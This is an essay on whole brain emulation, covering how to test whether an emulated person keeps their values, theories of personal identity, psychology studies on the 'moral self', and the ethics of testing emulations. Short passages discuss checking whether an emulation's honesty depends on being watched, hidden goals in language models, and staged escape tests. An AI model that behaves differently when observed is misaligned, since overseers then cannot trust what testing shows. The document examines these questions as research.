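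Real tissue could come from the lab-grown organoids that davidad wants to practise on. These can be thin enough to be transparent, so a microscope can record the whole organoid while its neurons fire. Researchers could also engineer the neurons to make scanning easier, for example by making important parts of each synapse glow. davidad is wary of such engineering because the methods being tested must eventually work on an ordinary brain.

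Unlike organoids, animals have preferences, and researchers can train some of those preferences. They could teach ten mice to prefer one harmless flavour and ten to prefer another, then give the brains to a team that didn't know which flavour each mouse had learned to prefer. The team would scan and emulate each brain and see which flavour the emulation chose. A generic mouse emulation would be right about half the time. The chance of guessing all 20 correctly at random would be about one in a million.

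With a little more work, the experiment could distinguish motives from habits. Psychologists do this with living animals by training them to press a lever for food and then letting them eat as much of that food as they want. An animal that presses because it wants the food will press less afterwards, while one acting from habit will carry on. If a mouse pressed less when full but its emulation did not, the emulation would have copied the action without the desire for food that motivated it. Researchers could also test the emulated mice when they were frightened or too hot, since the crab experiments suggest that hidden differences are most likely to show under stress.

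### Could anyone read a value from a scan?

The scan is the only part of Anna that investigators could still examine after her death. If they could read a preference directly from it, they could check the emulation against that preference even if no one had asked her the right question while she was alive.

No one can yet decode preferences from a brain's structure, but there is a prize for decoding memories. The challenge, as the podcast Brain Inspired describes it, is to look at all the synaptic connections in a brain and name one nontrivial memory that its owner had. The Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) planned to give four awards of $25,000 a year for ten years, partly to draw attention to the possibility that existing laboratory methods already preserve what makes each human brain unique. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, describes a later version with $25,000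 for each of four research papers and a $100,000 grand prize for the first true demonstration.

The Transmitter's *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* is a panel discussion whose speakers include researchers from Google, the Allen Institute and E11 Bio. Memories are probably easier to decode than values. An animal's memory of which arm of a maze contains food has a definite right answer, whereas how much Anna would sacrifice for a stranger is a matter of degree and may not depend on connections alone. A prize for predicting which of two trained mice was more willing to take a risk for food would come closer to a test of values.

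### Would access to the emulation's internals settle it?

Researchers would have far better access to an emulation than any neuroscientist has to a living brain. They could record every simulated neuron at every moment, pause the emulation, return it to an earlier state, and run it again with one receptor type switched off.

Researchers in AI interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, already have this kind of access to language models. If a model's developer allows it, they can inspect every number in the model. They can also find patterns of activity that correspond to particular ideas, and strengthen or suppress them to see how the model's answers change. Even with this access, researchers in 2026 cannot list all of a model's goals or prove that it has no hidden ones.

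In some ways an emulation would be harder to understand than a language model. Language models repeat a few simple kinds of component that their designers know how to fit together, whereas brains have many kinds of cell and nobody designed them. Experiments on a language model are also far cheaper than running an early emulation would be. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so the field has little capacity to develop methods for understanding emulations.

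In the discussion of davidad's plan, the interviewer asked how long it would take to create an organoid in the style of Chris Olah, a pioneer of AI interpretability who starts with the smallest system he doesn't understand and works up. Lisa Thiergart replied that starting small is always easier, but brains may depend on processes that appear only in the whole brain. She also thought someone would first have to define "fully understood", perhaps as predicting electrical activity within a certain error. Researchers might meet that standard for an emulation's neurons and still not know what the emulation cared about.

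But neuroscience suggests where investigators should look. They could provoke Anna's copy, watch its hypothalamus, and measure how long the angry state lasted. They could also check whether its ventromedial prefrontal cortex became active when it considered hurting someone. To tell whether the results matched Anna's, they would need recordings from the same regions of her brain, which current methods can barely provide. Without them, they could compare the copy only with people in general.

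Investigators could answer some questions about the copy without any record of Anna. For example, they could test whether its honesty depends on being watched by running it twice from the same saved state, changing only whether it believes anyone will see what it does, and tracing where the two runs begin to differ.

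## When is a flawed copy a different person, and does that matter?

Suppose the tests show that Anna's copy has most of her memories and all of her humour but is noticeably less honest. Her husband might say the copy is Anna with something wrong, as he would if she had had a stroke. Her sister might say Anna died on the day of the scan and the copy is somebody else. They could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the copy is the same person, because "the same" has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes qualitative identity, which means sharing properties and comes in degrees, from numerical identity, which holds only between a thing and itself. Identical twins share many properties but are numerically two people. A woman of 66 is numerically the same person she was at 16, even though she may have little in common with that girl.

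Value fidelity is a kind of qualitative identity, so testers could in principle measure it. But no test can show directly whether the copy is numerically identical to Anna. Answering that question requires a theory of what makes someone the same person over time.

### Theories of survival

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers applies the main theories to emulation. On biological theories, a person survives only as long as the brain or the living body does. The scan destroys Anna's brain, so no emulation could be Anna, however accurate. On psychological theories, a person survives if later memories, intentions and character follow from earlier ones in the right way. An accurate emulation could then be Anna, at least if it is conscious.

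Copying creates a problem for psychological theories of personal identity. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves its subject, Dave, unharmed, so that the original ("BioDave") and the emulation ("DigiDave") both exist. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his friends and possessions. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

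According to the closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave were gone. Critics find it odd that a person's survival should depend on whether somebody else exists.

Another answer is that Dave branches and has two successors. He can't be numerically identical to both, because they would then be identical to each other. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that psychological connection, rather than numerical identity, is what matters in survival. This connection can hold between one person and two successors, and it can be stronger or weaker.

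Chalmers leans towards a psychological theory of personal identity, and thinks branching is the best reply for someone who hopes to survive a scan. But he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo a scan that destroyed his brain.

All of these theories might be missing a fact about personal identity that nobody has discovered yet. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) compares personal identity to fatherhood. Before anyone knew about DNA, a person could reasonably have argued that being a child's father meant no more than acting as the father and having others accept it. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people care about. Kent thinks a future science of consciousness might do the same for personal identity, perhaps by showing that a person can have only one successor.

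### A hundred copies, each slightly worse

Philosophers usually apply these theories to perfect copies. We can apply them to flawed ones by imagining a series of emulations of Anna. Copy 0 is perfect. In copy 1, the builders have replaced 1% of the details that distinguish Anna from other people with the human average. In copy 2 they have replaced 2%, and so on up to copy 100, a generic human with none of Anna's distinguishing details. In each copy, the replacements are spread evenly across her memories, habits and values.

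Many of the copies in the series would seem like Anna to other people. In the earlier example, she repeated 90% of her own answers, and the average person's answers matched 75% of hers. If agreement falls steadily along the series, copy 50 would match 82.5% of her answers. It would have lost half of what is particular to her, but it would agree with her almost as often as a perfect copy would.

Parfit came closest to giving a threshold. He counted two people as strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct psychological links, such as memories and intentions, as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. If almost everything distinctive about Anna survives an ordinary night, the threshold falls near copy 50. But nobody knows how to count the links. Remembering a wedding could be one link or several hundred. Parfit also didn't think anything important happens at the halfway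 point. He imagined a similar series in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells until the result is someone just like Greta Garbo. He concluded that in the middle of the series there is no further truth about whether he has survived.

| View | Copy 0 | Copy 20 | Copy 80 | Where is the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Not Anna | Not Anna | Not Anna | Before the series starts, so fidelity makes no difference |
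| Psychological, using Parfit's "at least half" | Anna | Anna | Not Anna | Near copy 50, by convention |
| Parfit on what matters | All of it survives | Most of it survives | A little survives | Nowhere |
| Closest continuer | Anna | Anna, unless a better copy exists | Probably too distant | It moves when someone makes a better copy |
| Branching | A successor | Also a successor, even if copy 0 exists | Probably too distant | Wherever "close enough" ends, which nobody has defined |
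| Undiscovered further fact | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly somewhere exact, but nobody knows where |

Brain preservation researchers have no threshold either. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues asked specialists how long after death it would become impossible to trace 95% of a brain's synapses. They admit that 95% is arbitrary, because nobody knows how much of the wiring a person can lose. They cite an experiment in which cutting whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex destroyed thousands of synapses but did not significantly change which orientations those neurons responded to. Counting missing synapses would therefore be a poor way to measure how much of Anna was missing.

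Spreading the losses evenly also hides the possibility that some details matter more than others. If the builders had lost only 2% of Anna's details, but those included everything behind her capacity for guilt, the result would be very close to copy 0 by Parfit's count, though her family might disagree.

### Replacing Anna a little at a time

Chalmers's best argument for survival uses gradual replacement. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a circuit that works in exactly the same way. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, and harder still if the surgeons replace a single neuron at a time, since people lose neurons anyway. So after 100 months, the fully artificial Dave should still be Dave. If that is right, he should also survive if the surgeons do it over hours, or even seconds. Chalmers sees no obvious reason why replacing the whole brain at once should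 be different.

A sceptic can reply that many harmless-looking steps sometimes add up to a large change, and that survival might come in degrees, so that Dave gradually dies over the 100 months. Chalmers finds this implausible. His case is stronger because each new part works as well as the old one, so the final Dave thinks and behaves just as he would have without the surgery.

Lossy parts remove that advantage. If every circuit is slightly wrong, the final result could resemble copy 80. And if a 1% change never turns someone into a different person, then copy 100 is still Anna, even though it contains nothing particular to her. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to accept either that a single step somewhere in the series produces a different person or that survival comes in degrees.

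Parfit allowed a person to remain psychologically continuous with someone very different, as long as an unbroken chain of strong connections joins them. A woman of 66 can be continuous with a girl of 16 in this way. Anna could therefore go through 100 months of faulty replacement and remain the same person, even if she ended up with the mind of copy 80. But if the builders produced copy 80 directly from a bad scan, no chain would join it to her. The two procedures could produce identical computer files, and on this theory only the one that developed out of Anna month by month would be Anna. Both would make the same choices, and a hospital would have the same reasons to trust or distrust them.

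### What people treat as the core of a person

Strohminger and Nichols (2014) found in *The essential moral self* that most people seem to consider morals more important to personal identity than memory, which philosophers have often treated as central.

In one experiment, 148 Americans read about Jim, who needs new brain tissue after a car crash. In different versions of the story, he recovers unchanged, can no longer recognise objects, loses the memories of his own life, loses his desires, or loses his moral conscience. Readers rated their agreement that he was "still Jim" from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when he was unchanged, 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Since 4 was neutral, readers on average only leaned towards saying he was no longer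 Jim, even when he had lost his conscience.

In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change a person. Ratings averaged 61% for moral traits, 52% for personality traits, and about 40% each for desires, memories and perception. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53%, compared with 22% for memories of commuting. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, compared with 19% for celebrities. In three more experiments, about souls changing bodies, reincarnation and meeting an old friend after 40 years, moral traits also came first. *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records a successful repeat of the study in 2025.

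People might react differently to real changes than to imaginary pills, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people, mostly patients' spouses, through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour early; 114 had Alzheimer's disease; and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Relatives rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits and 15 other personality traits, reported symptoms such as memory loss, and said whether the patient still seemed like the same person underneath.

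ALS patients averaged 4.2 on a scale where 5 meant "completely" the same person. Alzheimer's patients averaged 3.4 and patients with frontotemporal dementia 3.0, although relatives rated the three illnesses as about equally disabling in daily life. Across all the patients, moral change was by far the strongest predictor of seeming like someone else, with a standardised effect of 0.73, where 0 means no relationship. Trouble with language had a small effect of 0.15, and memory loss had no detectable effect.

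The evidence that moral change affects whether relatives see a patient as the same person is stronger than the evidence that memory loss doesn't. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimated effect of memory loss was 0.28, about half that of moral change, though chance could explain a result of that size in a group of 114. But the same relative reported both the moral change and the loss of identity, so a wife who already felt she had lost her husband might have judged his morals more harshly.

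### Someone else, or just very different?

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that many of these experiments confuse similarity with identity. Someone who says that a friend "isn't the same person" since the divorce means that the friend has changed, not that the friend is literally someone else.

In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested this objection by repeating Jim's story and also asking how many people it described, apart from the doctors. Readers again agreed less that he was "still Jim" when he had lost his conscience than when he was unchanged. But 93% of those who read about the loss of conscience counted only one person, compared with 86% of those who read that he hadn't changed. They also agreed that the patient had been born in Chicago, where the story said Jim grew up.

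Nichols and Strohminger later reached a similar conclusion themselves. *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*, a notice from the Polish ethics centre INCET, describes a study they ran with Dranseika in Lithuanian, which has separate expressions for the two kinds of sameness. People who said that a morally altered person was dramatically different meant that the same person had changed greatly.

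Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) partly defend the original interpretation in *The moral self and moral duties*. They asked 290 people to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone they loved. When the swap caused no psychological change, 18% said that neither patient was really their loved one. The share rose to 32% if both patients had lost their memories and 40% if both had lost their consciences. The participants then had to decide which patient should get the only dose of a life-saving drug. They were more likely to save neither if the patients had lost their consciences, which suggests that the participants' sense of duty had changed too. But people might also refuse to save a patient who no longer minds hurting others, whoever they think that patient is.

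These studies can't settle whether a flawed copy is the same individual as Anna, because popular opinion could be wrong, but they help predict how her family would react. They would probably forgive a copy that had forgotten her holidays more readily than one that had become callous.

They might also miss a change for the better. According to PCI Registered Reports, which reviews psychology studies, Newman and colleagues found in 2014 that people attribute morally good changes to a person's "true self" more readily than bad ones. If Anna's copy were kinder than she was, her husband might feel that he was seeing the real Anna. But the copy would still have failed to keep her values, and the process that accidentally made it kinder might also have changed something he hadn't noticed.

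### Would the people who preserve brains call it revival?

Biostasis is the preservation of people after legal death in the hope that future technology can revive them. McKenzie and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 46 people who work in the field, and 22 replied. One question was whether whole brain emulation, carried out as well as possible, would revive them and let their experience continue. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards yes, including 13 who mostly or fully expected that it would. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not.

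The survey is small, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that people who work in biostasis are probably more optimistic than other scientists. The question was also about an emulation done "optimally", so the answers don't show how much loss the respondents would accept.

Philosophers are more evenly divided. In a recent survey, 40% said that a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere would kill the traveller, while 35% said the traveller would survive. Their answers depend heavily on their theory of identity. In an earlier survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, supporters of psychological theories favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while supporters of biological theories favoured death by 70% to 12%.

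Asking an emulation whether its source had survived wouldn't settle the question, because the answer would reflect what the source believed before the scan. One of the biostasis practitioners pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while a faithful emulation of a sceptic would be upset to discover what it was.

### When identity matters and when it doesn't

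A safety team can mostly ignore the question of identity. If a stroke took away Anna's capacity for guilt, she would still be Anna, but her hospital might be wise to take back her key to the medicine cupboard. If the biological theory is correct, a perfect copy of her would be a new person but would look after patients exactly as she did. The team needs to know whether the copy's values match Anna's, and whether Anna's were good enough to trust.

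The copy's beliefs about its identity could still affect its behaviour. If it thinks it is Anna, it may feel bound by promises she made and may want her house.

Courts can't avoid the question so easily. Under existing law, Anna would die when the scan destroyed her brain, and her property would go to her heirs. If a legislature wanted to treat some emulations as continuing people, it would have to decide which ones, and none of the theories supplies a usable threshold. It could set one by convention, as legislatures do when they make 18 the age of adulthood. But no fidelity threshold would settle which of two equally good copies owns Anna's house, because they couldn't both be its sole owner.

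The law also doesn't need the same answer for every purpose. A nursing regulator could license the copy by examining its skill and conduct, whoever it was. But if Anna had committed fraud before the scan, a court would need to know whether the copy was her. If it was somebody new, the court would be punishing an innocent person who remembered the crime.

Identity matters most to Anna when she decides whether to be scanned. If the biological theory is right, the procedure will kill her. If Parfit is right, waking up as copy 20 might be nearly as good as ordinary survival, and she could think of the scan as a risky operation that often leaves patients somewhat changed. She might agree even if she expected to die, because she was already dying or because she wanted someone like her to help raise her son. But if she expects to survive, she also has more to fear. McKenzie and colleagues mention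 that whoever controls the computer might not have the emulation's interests at heart, and note that this is more worrying for people who think the emulation would be them.

### What a flawed copy is owed

A copy that isn't Anna might still be a different person. If it can suffer, it has moral claims of its own, even if it is a poor copy of her.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that these claims conflict with the steps a company would take to make an emulation safe. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The earliest versions are incoherent, and later ones have mental lives like those of someone dreaming or in psychosis. Once Emma can think clearly, the company repeatedly tricks her into believing she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts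 her brain until she makes the choices it wants.

Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. Several of these are hard to avoid in any serious safety programme. The tests that might verify Anna's copy, such as staged thefts and deliberately damaged receptors, would raise many of the same objections.

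The company could claim self-defence, but the confused early versions threatened nobody, and the company created any danger the later ones posed. It could try to compensate Emma with a pleasant life afterwards, but that would do nothing for the versions it had already deleted. Or it could say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise succeed first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasoned this way, their fear of a race would help cause one. They think developers should delay creating such minds until they can answer these objections, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

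The problem remains even if we doubt that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as an ordinary person's. In their story, copies of her live through about ten billion subjective years in the last stage of testing alone. At 1%, the expected total is 100 million years of experience that matters as much as a human's.

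A faithful copy of a decent person should need less of this treatment than Emma, because its builders would have fewer values to change. Anna could also agree to the tests before her scan, whereas Emma had no single source who could agree for her. Whether Anna's agreement would count depends on whether she was consenting for herself or for someone else, and even if the copy is Anna, she would normally be free to change her mind. A copy that a scanning error had made more fearful than Anna might well refuse tests that she had accepted.

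Whether the copy is Anna also matters when deciding whether to repair it. Suppose engineers find the fault that made it less honest and offer to correct it. This looks like treating an injury if the copy is Anna, but if it is a new person who is content with its own character, changing its values to match a dead woman's looks much more like brainwashing. Either way, the hospital might be justified in keeping the copy away from patients, since that requires only evidence that it is dishonest.

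Builders would probably make many failed copies before a good one, and people who favour emulation disagree about whether deleting them would be killing. McKenzie and colleagues report that some think each copy becomes a distinct person as soon as it branches off, so deleting it is a death. Others think identity lies mainly in memories, so deleting a copy may be acceptable if the memories survive elsewhere. Kent asks whether running exactly the same life 1,000 times would be worth 1,000 lives or only one. Someone who answers "only one" might see little harm in deleting a perfect duplicate. That reasoning is weaker for a flawed copy, because its mix of Anna's character and the builders' mistakes may exist nowhere else.

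The builders could store failed copies instead of deleting them. But Bradley and Saad point out that saving more versions means creating more minds to be responsible for, and they ask what would stop someone from eventually destroying the backups.
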